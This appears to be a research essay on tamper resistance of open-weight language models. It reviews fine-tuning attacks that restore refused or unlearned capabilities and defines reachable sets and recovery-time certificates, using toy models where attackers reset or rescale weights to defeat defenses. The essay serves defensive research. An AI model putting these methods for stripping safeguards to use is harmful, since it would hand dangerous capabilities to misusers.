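# Why Model Defenses Built Against One Training Procedure Do Not Bind an Attacker Who Chooses Another

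## Open weights, fine-tuning and tamper resistance

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights (its trained parameters) anyone can download, run and modify. Well-known examples include the language models Llama from Meta, Qwen from Alibaba and gpt-oss from OpenAI. Before release, developers usually add safeguards, which are changes to the model meant to stop it from helping with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives when someone deliberately alters the weights, most often through fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on new data.

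Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to build tamper resistance into language models. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for these methods, reports that their results are hard to compare because papers use different attacks, metrics and assumptions about the attacker.

The problem is specific to open release. A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own servers, where it can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw a bad version. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside evaluators found that it flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. Anyone who downloads open weights can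 also switch off a filter that ships with them, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves, which the attacker has. Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so developers can aim only to increase the effort required.

### Training, from one weight to billions

Training is a search for weights that make a chosen number, the loss, small. The loss measures how badly the model does on some data. Take a model with a single weight w and suppose that its loss is (w − 3)², so that the best value is 3. Training starts at w = 0, where the loss is 9. The gradient is the slope of the loss at the current point, here 2(w − 3) = −6, and the negative sign means that the loss falls as w grows. Gradient descent moves the weight against the gradient, and the learning rate, a number that the person training the model picks, sets how far:

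new w = w − (learning rate × gradient)

With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight goes from 0 to 0.6, then to 1.08, and gradually approaches 3. With a learning rate of 1.1, it goes to 6.6, then back to −1.32, and ends up farther from 3 with every step. The largest learning rate that still converges depends on the loss's curvature, meaning how sharply it bends as w changes.

The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, and plain gradient descent is the simplest one. AdamW, a common choice for language models, keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the step separately for each weight, so it can take the weights along quite a different path than gradient descent would from the same starting point on the same data.

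A language model learns in the same way, but with billions of weights. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a batch of text, and the gradient has one slope per weight. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest round of training, uses a huge and varied collection of text. For example, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained the models in *Deep Ignorance*, which have 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens.

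Fine-tuning runs the same training loop again, starting from the released weights θ. The trainer looks for a change Δθ that makes the desired answers more probable under θ + Δθ. The arithmetic is the same whether those answers summarize contracts or explain how to commit a crime, which is a large part of why a developer cannot simply permit one kind of fine-tuning and block the other.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that needs far less memory than full fine-tuning. Much of a language model consists of large tables of weights, or matrices. Suppose one of them, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096). Their product has the same shape as W, and the model computes with W + BA. The trainer adjusts only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original count. Hossain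 and colleagues list LoRA among the methods that make tampering easy. It is also a different training procedure from full fine-tuning, because the gradient updates A and B instead of W, and the total change to W must be the product of two such thin matrices. Defenders use LoRA too, and O'Brien and colleagues installed one of their comparison safeguards with it.

### Refusal training, unlearning and data filtering

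After pretraining, developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, using example answers or human judgments of which answer is better. Brief fine-tuning can undo this training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, a safety-trained Meta model, on ten examples for five gradient steps, and the share of harmful requests that drew a maximally harmful answer rose from 0.3% to 50%. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) proposes to address this weakness by reinforcing refusals inside the fine-tuning objective. This can help a company that sells fine-tuning as a service and controls how it runs, but an attacker who holds the weights chooses the objective and can leave the reinforcement out.

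Unlearning tries to remove a model's capabilities rather than train it to refuse requests. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a model with two losses. One moves its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) on hazardous text towards those of a novice in the subject, and the other keeps its activations on ordinary text near their original values. On WMDP-Bio, a four-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge where guessing scores 25%, the accuracy of Zephyr, a 7-billion-weight model, fell from 65.5% to 29.3%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, although it dropped sharply on MMLU's virology questions.

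Filtering removes documents from the pretraining data before the model is trained. O'Brien and colleagues made a list of terms from a collection of biology papers and discarded documents that contained at least two of them. Their stricter filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, and the resulting models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. A year earlier, Li and colleagues had objected that a user can put the missing knowledge back through fine-tuning. The protection filtering offers therefore depends on how much work that takes.

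### Suppressed and removed capabilities

Suppose one developer trains a language model to answer every question about the Sicilian Defence, a chess opening, with "I don't know". Another filters every game and article that mentions the opening out of the training data. Both models give the same useless answer. Training the first model on a few examples of ordinary chess talk may fully restore its ability, including on variations the examples never touch, because the developer only suppressed the capability and the weights that encode the opening are still largely in place. The second model has to learn the opening from games, as it would any new subject, because its developer removed the capability.

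A model's answers at release do not show whether unlearning removed information or only hid it, and probing its activations may not either. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on their unlearned models. The probes did little better than chance, which they took as evidence that unlearning had done more than hide the information. Yet they also report that their method does not prevent relearning in open models. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) measures that weakness in RMU, an unlearning method taken from Li and colleagues' work. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5% on WMDP-Bio without a defense and 31.2% after RMU. After fine-tuning attacks, its score rose to 64.9%, averaged over 26 attacks.

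A recovery like that suggests the capability was suppressed rather than removed, but doesn't prove it, because the attacker's data may itself teach some of the answers. A model that never saw the material is a better baseline. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards in the same study withstood. But filters miss some material, and related knowledge helps a model relearn, so the difference between suppressing a capability and removing it is one of degree. The natural measure is recovery time, the number of updates a given procedure needs to bring a capability back to a stated level. The same weights can recover quickly under one procedure and slowly under another.

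### The attacker's aims and means

Tamirisa and colleagues formalized the contest between developer and attacker in terms that much of the later work shares. A developer releases weights θ_G with a safeguard G. One metric scores safety and another scores general capability. The attacker applies a procedure that turns θ_G into new weights θ_G′ and tries to minimize the safety score. The safeguard counts as tamper-resistant if the safety score stays high "across a broad range of strong test-time adversarial attacks".

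Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker with unrestricted access to the weights but limited compute, such as enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning. They assume the attacker will not use a significant fraction of the compute that pretraining took, because anyone with that much could train a model without safeguards. This limit still allows long attacks. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 300 million tokens, less than a tenth of one percent of the 550 billion used in pretraining. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, but they leave open whether finding suitable training data would slow an attacker down. Tamirisa and colleagues also exclude jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying without changing its weights.

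An attacker wants to restore a model's harmful abilities without damaging its other capabilities. Hossain and colleagues therefore count a model as tampered with only if it complies with more harmful requests and largely keeps its general capabilities. In their main comparison, they accept a relative drop of at most 10% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When they lifted that limit, some attacks produced models that scored as very harmful but had lost much of the competence that would make them useful to a criminal.

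The developer must also keep the model useful. As Tamirisa and colleagues observe, overwriting the weights with noise would give strong tamper resistance, but the model would be worthless. Reports of tamper resistance therefore need to include the model's capability, measured both before and after the attack.

### Scoring knowledge and compliance

WMDP-Bio is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. One version of the benchmark has 4,157 questions, 1,520 of them in WMDP-Bio; Tamirisa and colleagues used a version with 3,668 questions in total. Experts wrote the questions about knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of dangerous knowledge, so that the test itself would not teach people how to cause harm. To check that the public questions are a good proxy for dangerous knowledge, Li and colleagues also tested two models on 122 biology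 questions they judged too sensitive to publish. The models scored about the same on these as on the public set, both before and after unlearning.

According to Li and colleagues, a low score means that the model probably lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need, but a high score does not show that it is dangerous, since it may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. A low score is weaker evidence when the weights are open, because an attacker can fine-tune the model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 31.2% after RMU, close to guessing, and fine-tuning then restored most of the lost accuracy. Only the score after an attack measures tamper resistance. Researchers still pair the test with MMLU to measure how much a defense reduces general performance, as in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), a paper on unlearning.

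For refusals the usual measure is a harmfulness score. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built theirs after finding that many reported jailbreaks produced nothing of use. One paper had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for the trick of translating a request into Scots Gaelic; when Souly and colleagues tried it, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. StrongREJECT puts 313 forbidden requests to a model, and a second language model grades each answer:

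score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

The term "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The grader rates the answer's specificity and persuasiveness from 1 to 5, and the formula uses those ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal therefore scores 0, as does a compliant answer with no content. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 5 for persuasiveness scores 0.875. Souly and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.85 between this grader and human raters on 17 jailbreak methods. Searching the answers for refusal phrases gave a correlation of −0.39.

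On this scale, undefended models seem to resist tampering poorly, and defended models not much better. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defenses. For every model, they found at least one attack that raised the average score above 0.74 while staying within the 10% limit on lost capability.

A model pretrained on filtered data could comply with every StrongREJECT request and still do badly on WMDP-Bio. A person with internet access could write a good answer to each StrongREJECT request within an hour, so a high score shows that a model is willing to comply and moderately able, but is little evidence of expert knowledge.

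Any score a paper reports describes only the models that particular attacks produced. Tamirisa and colleagues trained their safeguard against simulated fine-tuning and tested it with 26 attacks that varied the optimizer, learning rate, batch size and data. An attacker can still choose a procedure that nobody simulated or tested. Tamper resistance in the full sense concerns the reachable set, which is every model that some procedure can produce from the released weights within the budget. Casper and colleagues warn that safeguards which look robust to some kinds of tampering have failed against others.

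## The set of reachable models and the single training path

A developer releases one set of weights, θ. An attacker picks a procedure A, runs it for t updates and ends up with new weights, A_t(θ). The procedure includes everything the attacker fixes: the data, the loss, the optimizer, the schedule, which weights may change, and anything the attacker does to the weights before training starts. Let F be the attack family, meaning the set of procedures under consideration, and let C be the budget. The reachable set is then

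R(θ; F, C) = { A_t(θ) : A is in F, and preparing the weights and running t updates costs at most C }

Tampering succeeds if this set contains even one model that is harmful enough and capable enough for the attacker's purpose. A fine-tuning run produces a series of models in the set, A_1(θ), A_2(θ) and so on. When a researcher reports that fine-tuning failed to restore a capability, the finding covers only the models on that one path.

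The idea of reachability is older than the work on tamper resistance. Achille, Mbeng and Soatto (2018), in *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks*, studied when fine-tuning can take a network from one task to another. They modeled stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from small random batches of data, as noisy downhill motion. They derived the probability that it moves from one set of weights to another in a given time as the product of two factors. One depends only on how far the loss falls between the two points, and the other sums over the paths between them, weighted by how likely training is to follow each. If no likely path exists, fine-tuning will probably fail, even if the loss at the target weights is low. But this result covers only one optimizer, and an attacker who switches to another changes which paths are likely, so the set of reachable models has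 to include those reached by other training procedures.

### Recovery time

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give recovery time an exact form, which they call the loss hitting time:

τ(θ; A) = the smallest t at which the expected loss on the attack data is at most ε

Someone has to choose the threshold ε, and the expectation averages over random elements of the attack, such as batch order. If the loss never reaches ε, the recovery time is infinite. The formula uses only the attack data, but Rosati and colleagues note that one can count only attacks that keep the model's other abilities within a fixed tolerance, similar to the 10% limit of Hossain and colleagues.

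One of their toy models has a single weight a and outputs a·x, where x is either +1 or −1. The attacker wants the output to equal x, which requires a = 1. The developer releases the model with a = 0. Since x² = 1, the loss is ½(a − 1)², and each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance between a and 1 by (1 − η). For ε = 0.01, the recovery time is 19 updates with a learning rate of 0.1, 3 updates with 0.5 and a single update with 1. With a learning rate of 2, the weight alternates between 0 and 2, so the loss stays at ½ and the recovery time is infinite.

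All four numbers belong to the same released model, so "the recovery time of this model" means nothing until someone names the procedure.

### Certificates for one procedure and for a family

An experimenter measures recovery time by running an attack. A certificate is a guarantee given in advance, a lower bound B on recovery time that the developer computes from some property of the released weights. Rosati and colleagues call a certificate attack-relative if it holds for a single procedure, and robust if it holds for every procedure in a family:

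attack-relative: B ≤ τ(θ; A)

robust: B ≤ the minimum of τ(θ; A) over all A in F

In the one-weight model, a developer who considers only the learning rate 0.1 can truthfully certify that recovery takes at least 19 updates. Adding 0.5 to the family lowers the largest true bound to 3, and adding 1 lowers it to 1. Adding 2, which is useless for recovery, changes nothing because the bound depends only on the fastest procedure. In any model, enlarging the family can only lower the robust recovery time or leave it unchanged, because the larger family still contains all the old procedures. This is a particular problem for open release, because downloaded weights stay the same while the list of published attack methods grows.

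A certificate also has to hold for every model with the same value of the measured property, so its bound can't exceed the recovery time of the model that recovers fastest. Rosati and colleagues use this argument to rule out certificates based only on mutual information, which measures how much a model reveals about the harmful material. The one-weight model above has zero mutual information but recovers in one update.

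Some theorems in this field look more like robust certificates than they are. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the harmful loss that remains after a given number of training steps. The proof assumes full-batch gradient descent and a learning rate within a certain range, and the paper leaves the extension to random batches for later work. The bound also depends on the size of the gradient at each point the attacker passes through. A developer can shape the gradient at the released weights but doesn't know what it will be at later points, so the theorem is a good guide to designing a defense, but the developer can't calculate the bound at release.

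### The cost of preparing the weights

Rosati and colleagues count updates from the moment training starts. An attacker may first transform the weights, and they require anyone who wants to certify the cost of computation to state the cost of that preparation separately. Without this rule the count would be worthless, since an attacker could train a whole new model, call that "preparation", and report a recovery time of one update. What matters to the attacker is the total:

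total cost = preparation + trial runs + (updates × cost per update)

Preparation can take very little computation. For example, one rescaling that leaves a language model's outputs unchanged takes a single pass over some of its matrices and needs no data. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo a broad class of defenses that work by slowing training, but doing so requires a linear increase in the model's size. This preparation also raises the last term, because a larger model needs more computation for every update.

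The minimum over a family of training procedures counts only the training needed by an attacker who already knows the best one. Real attackers also need trial runs to find it. In an experiment on a small BERT language model, Rosati and colleagues ran each attack at three learning rates and reported the fastest, a search that takes at most three times as much training as one full run. Searching dozens of different methods would take far more. But only the first attacker has to do the search, because anyone who finds a working procedure can publish it or the resulting weights.

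### Two releases with the same behavior

Rosati and colleagues use a model with two weights to show how much can depend on the path. It outputs a·b·x, and again x is +1 or −1 and the attacker wants the output to equal x. The loss is ½(ab − 1)², and its slopes are

slope for a = b(ab − 1)

slope for b = a(ab − 1)

Suppose one developer releases this model at (a, b) = (0, 1) and another releases it at (0, 0). Both versions output 0 for every input, so both perfectly satisfy an unlearning objective that pushes the output towards zero. A developer therefore cannot use the unlearning loss to choose between them.

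At (0, 1), the slope for a is 1 × (0 − 1) = −1 and the slope for b is 0. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 moves the weights to (1, 1), where the output is exactly x, so the recovery time is one update.

At (0, 0), both slopes are zero because each has the other weight as a factor. Gradient descent never moves from there, whatever the learning rate, so its recovery time is infinite.

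An attacker can set b to 1 before training. The output is still 0 because a is still 0, but the weights now match those of the other release, and one update completes the recovery. The attacker can therefore reach any model from (0, 0) that is reachable from (0, 1) by first overwriting one number. The reverse also holds if the attacker may set b to 0. Once the family includes resetting b, the two releases have the same reachable set, apart from the effort of one reset, even though gradient descent alone recovers the model immediately from (0, 1) and never from (0, 0).

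The attacker doesn't even need to know the right value for b. The point (0, 0) is a saddle, where the gradient is zero but the loss decreases in some directions. Adding 0.1 to both weights makes the gradient nonzero, and gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5 then brings the loss below 0.01 in seven updates. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues similarly note that if a developer tries to leave a model stuck at a bad local minimum, noisy versions of gradient descent can escape it.

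Rosati and colleagues also built a larger version of the example on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, for sorting news articles into four topics. The model's features pass through a matrix B and then a matrix A. They trained B, set A to zero, and multiplied B by a scale s, trying 14 values. All 14 releases gave identical outputs. They then trained only A, always with the same learning rate, until the model classified 70% of the validation articles correctly. This took a median of one update with s = 1 and 306 with s = 0.02. With s = 0.015 or less, none of the five runs reached 70% within 500 updates.

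For every scale above zero, that delay comes from keeping the learning rate fixed. Training at scale s with learning rate η is mathematically equivalent to training at scale 1 with learning rate η·s², so an attacker can recover the fast run by dividing the learning rate by s². At s = 0, no learning rate helps, as at (0, 0). Rosati and colleagues describe this case as a control for their particular attack, "not a claim of resistance to unrestricted weight modifications".

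The two-weight model makes the attacker's task look too easy. Resetting b means choosing one number, and almost any number will do. An attacker facing s = 0 has to fill a whole matrix. Random numbers may be good enough, because the underlying model still supplies its features, or the attacker may have to train a new B. If the missing piece were a large part of a language model, the reset could take as much training as learning the capability from scratch.

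Nguyen and colleagues try to give a full-sized language model something like the level ground at (0, 0). Their defense, BECON, penalizes any drop in the harmful loss after one small step in the direction that would lower it fastest, which keeps the harmful gradient small around the released weights. They then fine-tuned a defended Llama-2-7B on harmful examples alone. It gave harmful answers to 1.0% of the test prompts after 5 passes through the data, 3.4% after 10, 27.5% after 20 and 50.2% after 50. A learning rate five times as high raised the figure from 1.0% to 34.3%. Because BECON makes the gradient small rather than zero, fine-tuning can still lower the harmful loss, only more slowly. Nguyen and colleagues themselves write that the method slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it.

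### Three claims about a safeguard

People who call a model tamper-resistant may mean that a particular attack failed, that all attacks of a certain kind fail, or that no attack within the attacker's budget succeeds. Only the last is a claim about the whole set of reachable models, and it is the one a developer needs to decide whether to publish the weights.

For the release at (0, 0), all three are easy to check. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 fails. It also fails with every other learning rate, for any number of steps, and the proof takes one line. But an attacker whose budget allows one reset and one update succeeds. So a developer who has proved that a whole kind of attack fails may still know nothing about what an attacker with a given budget can do.

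Early definitions in this literature cover only supervised fine-tuning attacks, which train a model on example answers. The condition in *Representation Noising* (2024) is that a defended model should maximize the minimum number of training steps a successful attack needs, which is robust recovery time for that family of attacks. In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), a model has strong resistance if its harmfulness stays below a threshold for any number of steps, and weak resistance if crossing the threshold takes more steps than the attacker can run. That framework leaves out reinforcement learning and direct editing of the weights, but it recommends testing a defense with attacks designed against it. For instance, if a guarantee assumes gradient methods, researchers might try Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss. At (0, 0), however, Newton's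 method would not move either, because its step is proportional to the gradient, and the attack that works there is one most people wouldn't call training.

The claim that an attack failed can depend on when the experimenter stopped. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) ran a fine-tuning attack for longer without changing its data or objective. They tested six defenses on four models at three learning rates, and in all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release. However, one defense kept harmfulness low throughout on Zephyr-7B. That is evidence about the procedures they ran, but it doesn't show what would happen with a different loss or with a reset before training.

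The set of procedures that matters for release is much wider than fine-tuning. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists fine-tuning, model editing, pruning (deleting weights), quantization (storing weights at lower precision), merging with other models and distillation, among others, as part of a worst-case analysis. Nobody can run every procedure on that list. A single successful attack refutes the claim that no attack within the budget works, but failed attacks can't prove it, although a hundred varied failures are much better evidence than one.

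### Why the definition needs a budget

With an unlimited budget, an attacker could reach the same set of models from every release. Anyone can overwrite a model's weights, and someone with unlimited data and computing power could find useful new ones by training a model from scratch. No release, however well defended, would then be tamper resistant. With a budget of zero, the reachable set contains only the released model, so an ordinary safety test of that model is enough. Tamper resistance is a useful idea only between these extremes, where one can ask how large a budget an attacker needs to reach a harmful and capable model, and how that compares with the budget needed to get such a model another way.

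Researchers therefore limit the resources of the attackers they consider. Like Tamirisa and colleagues, *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* excludes anyone who can afford to train a language model from scratch, and it leaves those attackers to compute governance, meaning policy on access to large amounts of computing power. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues exclude both those attackers and anyone who can afford to distill the model, which involves training a new model to imitate its outputs. Distillation can cost much less than training from scratch, so this second exclusion removes a good deal more from the reachable set and weakens any guarantee that depends on it.

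A limit on the attacker's training steps can also be too low. Zloczower and colleagues cite advice from research on adversarial attacks that there are few realistic settings in which an attacker can run 100 iterations but not 1,000. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that even the 10,000 steps their filtered models withstood are not very many in absolute terms. They think good training data may be scarcer than computing power. An attacker with plenty of computing power might still lack suitable text, so a limit stated only in steps can be a very poor measure of what that attacker can do.

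## The argument, premise by premise

The argument that a defense of this kind cannot stop an attacker has four premises:

1. A release fixes the model's weights and nothing that happens to them afterwards.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure after seeing the weights.
3. The developer has shown that the defense works only against the procedures its makers used or simulated.
4. Some other procedure within the attacker's budget produces a model that is both harmful and useful.

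The strong conclusion is that the defense does not bind the attacker, meaning that someone willing to spend that budget can get what they want from the released weights.

Premises 1 to 3 don't establish that some cheap training procedure would produce the harmful behavior. Suppose a developer releases a small network that reads handwritten digits, and reports that one fine-tuning run failed to make it explain how to build a bomb. Anyone can download the network and train it however they like, and the developer has tried just one procedure, so all three premises are true. But no cheap procedure would make the network explain how to build a bomb.

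These premises support only a weaker conclusion, that the developer's tests are not evidence about procedures unlike the ones tested. This is a claim about what the developer knows, while the strong conclusion is about what the attacker can do. The weaker conclusion still matters in practice because the decision to publish weights depends on every procedure an attacker could afford.

The strong conclusion depends almost entirely on premise 4. Premises 1 and 2 establish that the attacker is free to run any procedure that works. If one exists, the defense fails however many others the developer tested, so premise 3 only explains how the developer could have missed it. Whether one exists is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between models, harms and budgets. For example, an attack that makes a Llama model willing to write insults does not show whether a model trained on filtered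 data can learn virology with little training.

Rosati and colleagues rule out certificates based only on mutual information, but they add that unlearning and filtering may still slow an attack.

### Partly protected releases

Premise 1 assumes that the attacker can change every weight. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which the developer locks a small part of the weights and leaves the rest open to training. If the lock holds, the release does constrain later training, because the locked part controls which examples the rest of the model can learn from.

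Their locked part comes after the last of the model's main layers. At that point the model represents each token as a list of numbers h, its hidden state. The locked layer multiplies h by a single number s:

output = s × h, where s = h W hᵀ

The developer computes the matrix W in advance from a set of harmful examples, so that hW is zero or nearly zero for all of them. A second locked layer computes s from the output and divides by it to recover the original h.

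Suppose that h has only two numbers, that the second is always zero for harmful examples, and that W keeps only the second. For a harmless example with h = (3, 2), s is 2² = 4 and the layer outputs (12, 8). The next layer squares the 8 to get 64, takes the cube root to recover s = 4, and divides by it to return (3, 2). For a harmful example with h = (3, 0), s is 0. Every term in the layer's gradient contains hW, so the gradient is also zero and the example does not update the earlier layers.

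The output is now (0, 0), and no later layer can recover (3, 0) from it. Huang and colleagues therefore choose W so that harmful examples give small values instead of exact zeros, and add a gate that compares the length of hW with the length of h. If the ratio is at or below a threshold, the gate sets the gradient to zero. A harmful example at (3, 0.1) has a ratio of about 0.03 and the harmless one at (3, 2) has a ratio of about 0.55, so a threshold of 0.1 would separate them.

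The gate worked in their experiments. They fine-tuned two models on 100 harmful examples from JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests. Without a defense, the share of these requests that drew a harmful answer rose from 4% to 55% for Qwen3-14B and from 1% to 74% for Llama-3.1-8B. With the gate, it stayed at 4% and 1%, and it didn't rise on two other datasets either. But on one of those, BeaverTails, the threshold that blocked every harmful example also blocked 21% of the safe ones for Qwen and 31% for Llama, which would get in the way of legitimate fine-tuning.

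The JailbreakBench test favored the defense, because the developers had computed W from the same 100 examples the attacker trained on. Huang and colleagues report that large enough updates can break through when some harmful examples fall outside the protected region. Their attacker also has a single GPU and about a hundred harmful examples, and trains only the last five main layers.

More importantly, Huang and colleagues assume that the lock holds. Their threat model excludes attackers who delete, bypass, replace or independently retrain the protected part, on the grounds that doing so takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That is doubtful for this design without further measures, because the two locked layers return h unchanged and the model would give the same answers without them. Huang and colleagues suggest fusing the layers with neighboring computation, so that an attacker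 who removed them would have to retrain part of the model, but their experiments assume that the protection holds.

A partly protected release is thus a real exception to premise 1, but only because the developer has given up some of what makes a release open. The defense also now depends on how secure the protected weights are, rather than on how the model responds to training. Those weights have to run on the attacker's own computer, and the developer needs a reason to think the attacker can't separate them from the rest.

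### Attackers with little skill or compute

Under Premise 2, the attacker can choose any training procedure. Many people who fine-tune a model run a standard script with its default settings, so they make little use of that freedom. If an attacker will only ever run that script, the developer can test the procedure it uses.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues distinguish a safety regime from a security regime. In the safety regime, nobody is trying to defeat the defense, which is meant to prevent accidental misuse. In the security regime, there are motivated attackers with varying skills and budgets. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customer-service transcripts is in the safety regime. It has no reason to look for a way around the defense, but even harmless training data can weaken refusals, so a defense that survives ordinary fine-tuning would help the company. The argument doesn't apply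 to this use of defenses, since premise 2 is about an attacker.

A defense that breaks the standard script will stop malicious people with little skill as long as nobody more skilled helps them. But a skilled attacker can publish the altered weights, so the defense has to withstand the most capable person willing to share them.

How much protection friction gives also depends on the harm. If a defense delays the spread of a model that makes sexual images of real people, or keeps half of its would-be users away, it prevents some of the damage. With biological weapons, one success could be a catastrophe, so a defense that stops nearly everyone may still not be enough. But it might be enough against an unskilled attacker working alone, and some attackers who want such a weapon would presumably avoid asking for help in public.

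### Defenses against adversarial examples

The best-known precedent for the argument comes from image recognition. An attacker can often change a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet a classifier mislabels it. To find such a picture, called an adversarial example, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels instead of the weights and follows it until the network gets the picture wrong. A common test allows each pixel to change by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

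*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Their developers claimed, without proof, that all nine could withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they made the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples.

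One of the seven defenses replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Changing the pixel from 0.66 to 0.67 doesn't change this code, so the loss stays the same and the gradient gives the attacker no direction. Its developers attacked it with a method designed for such codes, and the network still labeled about half of the images correctly. Athalye and colleagues ran the network as usual but computed the gradient as though the code rose smoothly with the pixel value, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

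Another defense resized and padded every image at random. Its makers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack over many more random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random versions of the image, and accuracy again fell to zero. They defeated six of the seven defenses completely and the seventh partially, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

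*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains that obfuscated gradients make the image changes that fool a network harder to find without removing them, and that it is difficult to tell from test results whether a defense has hidden these changes or removed them. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, for example that random search finds adversarial examples where a gradient method finds none. They cautioned that the list might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers nevertheless began to treat the list as a sufficient test, and argues that it is not.

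The parallel with weights is close in some respects. In the two-weight model, gradient descent stalls at (0, 0) because the gradient there is zero, although weights that solve the attacker's task are a short distance away. The gate in *Gradient Immunity* is an even closer match, since it leaves the hidden state unchanged and interferes only with the gradient, and one of the 2018 techniques was made for components whose output is roughly the same as their input. In both fields, the defender also commits first. Athalye and colleagues observed that a critic has to show only one way past a defense, while its maker has to show that none exists.

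In other respects the comparison fails. The attacker in 2018 had to keep every pixel within a narrow range, so a defense could in principle ensure that no image within that range fooled the model. The paper set aside two further defenses that came with proofs. An attacker who holds a model's weights can overwrite any of them, limited only by cost. The developer is therefore in a worse position than someone defending an image classifier.

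Tampering with a language model, however, is much harder than fooling a classifier. Fooling a classifier takes one wrong label on one picture, and the attacker can see at once that it worked. Someone who tampers with a language model wants competent answers to many requests, and may lack both the data to train for them and the expertise to check them. A small change to a picture is nearly always enough to produce a wrong label, but a small change to a model's weights may not be enough to add knowledge that was never in its training data. So I would not assume the 2018 result will hold for every defense of open-weight models. It is good evidence against defenses that leave a capability in the model and try to make it hard to recover, and much weaker evidence against filtering the training data.

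### Resistance beyond the tested attacks

The "only" in premise 3 is ambiguous. It may mean that a defense works only against the attacks its makers tried, or that its makers have shown it to work only against those attacks. The first reading is false for some defenses, which also work against attacks their makers didn't try.

Two of the nine image defenses did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their accuracy below what had been claimed. The stronger of the two was adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. The examples came from a single gradient method, but the network withstood other attacks too. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, at the 0.031 limit. However, training on examples with a cap on the change to each pixel gives only limited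 robustness to attacks constrained by some other measure of distance.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues report comparable results for weights. Their defense, SpecDef, rescales parts of a model to raise its curvature sharply, which makes ordinary training steps unstable. They attacked it with Sophia, Muon and AdaHessian, three optimizers that take curvature or the geometry of the weights into account. At high enough settings of the defense, training broke down under all three. They had a theoretical reason to expect this, since these optimizers only approximate the curvature. The same theory led them to a way of enlarging the model that undoes the defense.

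A defense can also generalize across data. In *Gradient Immunity*, harmful examples that the developers had left out when computing W still tended to have lower ratios than safe ones, so a suitable threshold could block many of them too.

On the second reading, premise 3 is true of nearly every current defense, but the weaker conclusion needs a qualification, because test results do carry over to other procedures when there is a reason for them to. If fine-tuning fails at learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.00003, it will probably fail at 0.00002, because training usually changes gradually between such values. Neither failure is evidence about what happens when an attacker replaces a layer.

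Understanding why a defense works is therefore more useful than testing another dozen attacks of the same type. It lets the developer predict which untested procedures ought to fail and where to look for one that won't. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen recent defenses and found that each relied on limited assumptions about the attacker, such as a short simulated attack or a bounded change to the weights. The developer's reason for confidence doesn't extend to attackers outside those assumptions.

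### A harmful and useful model within budget

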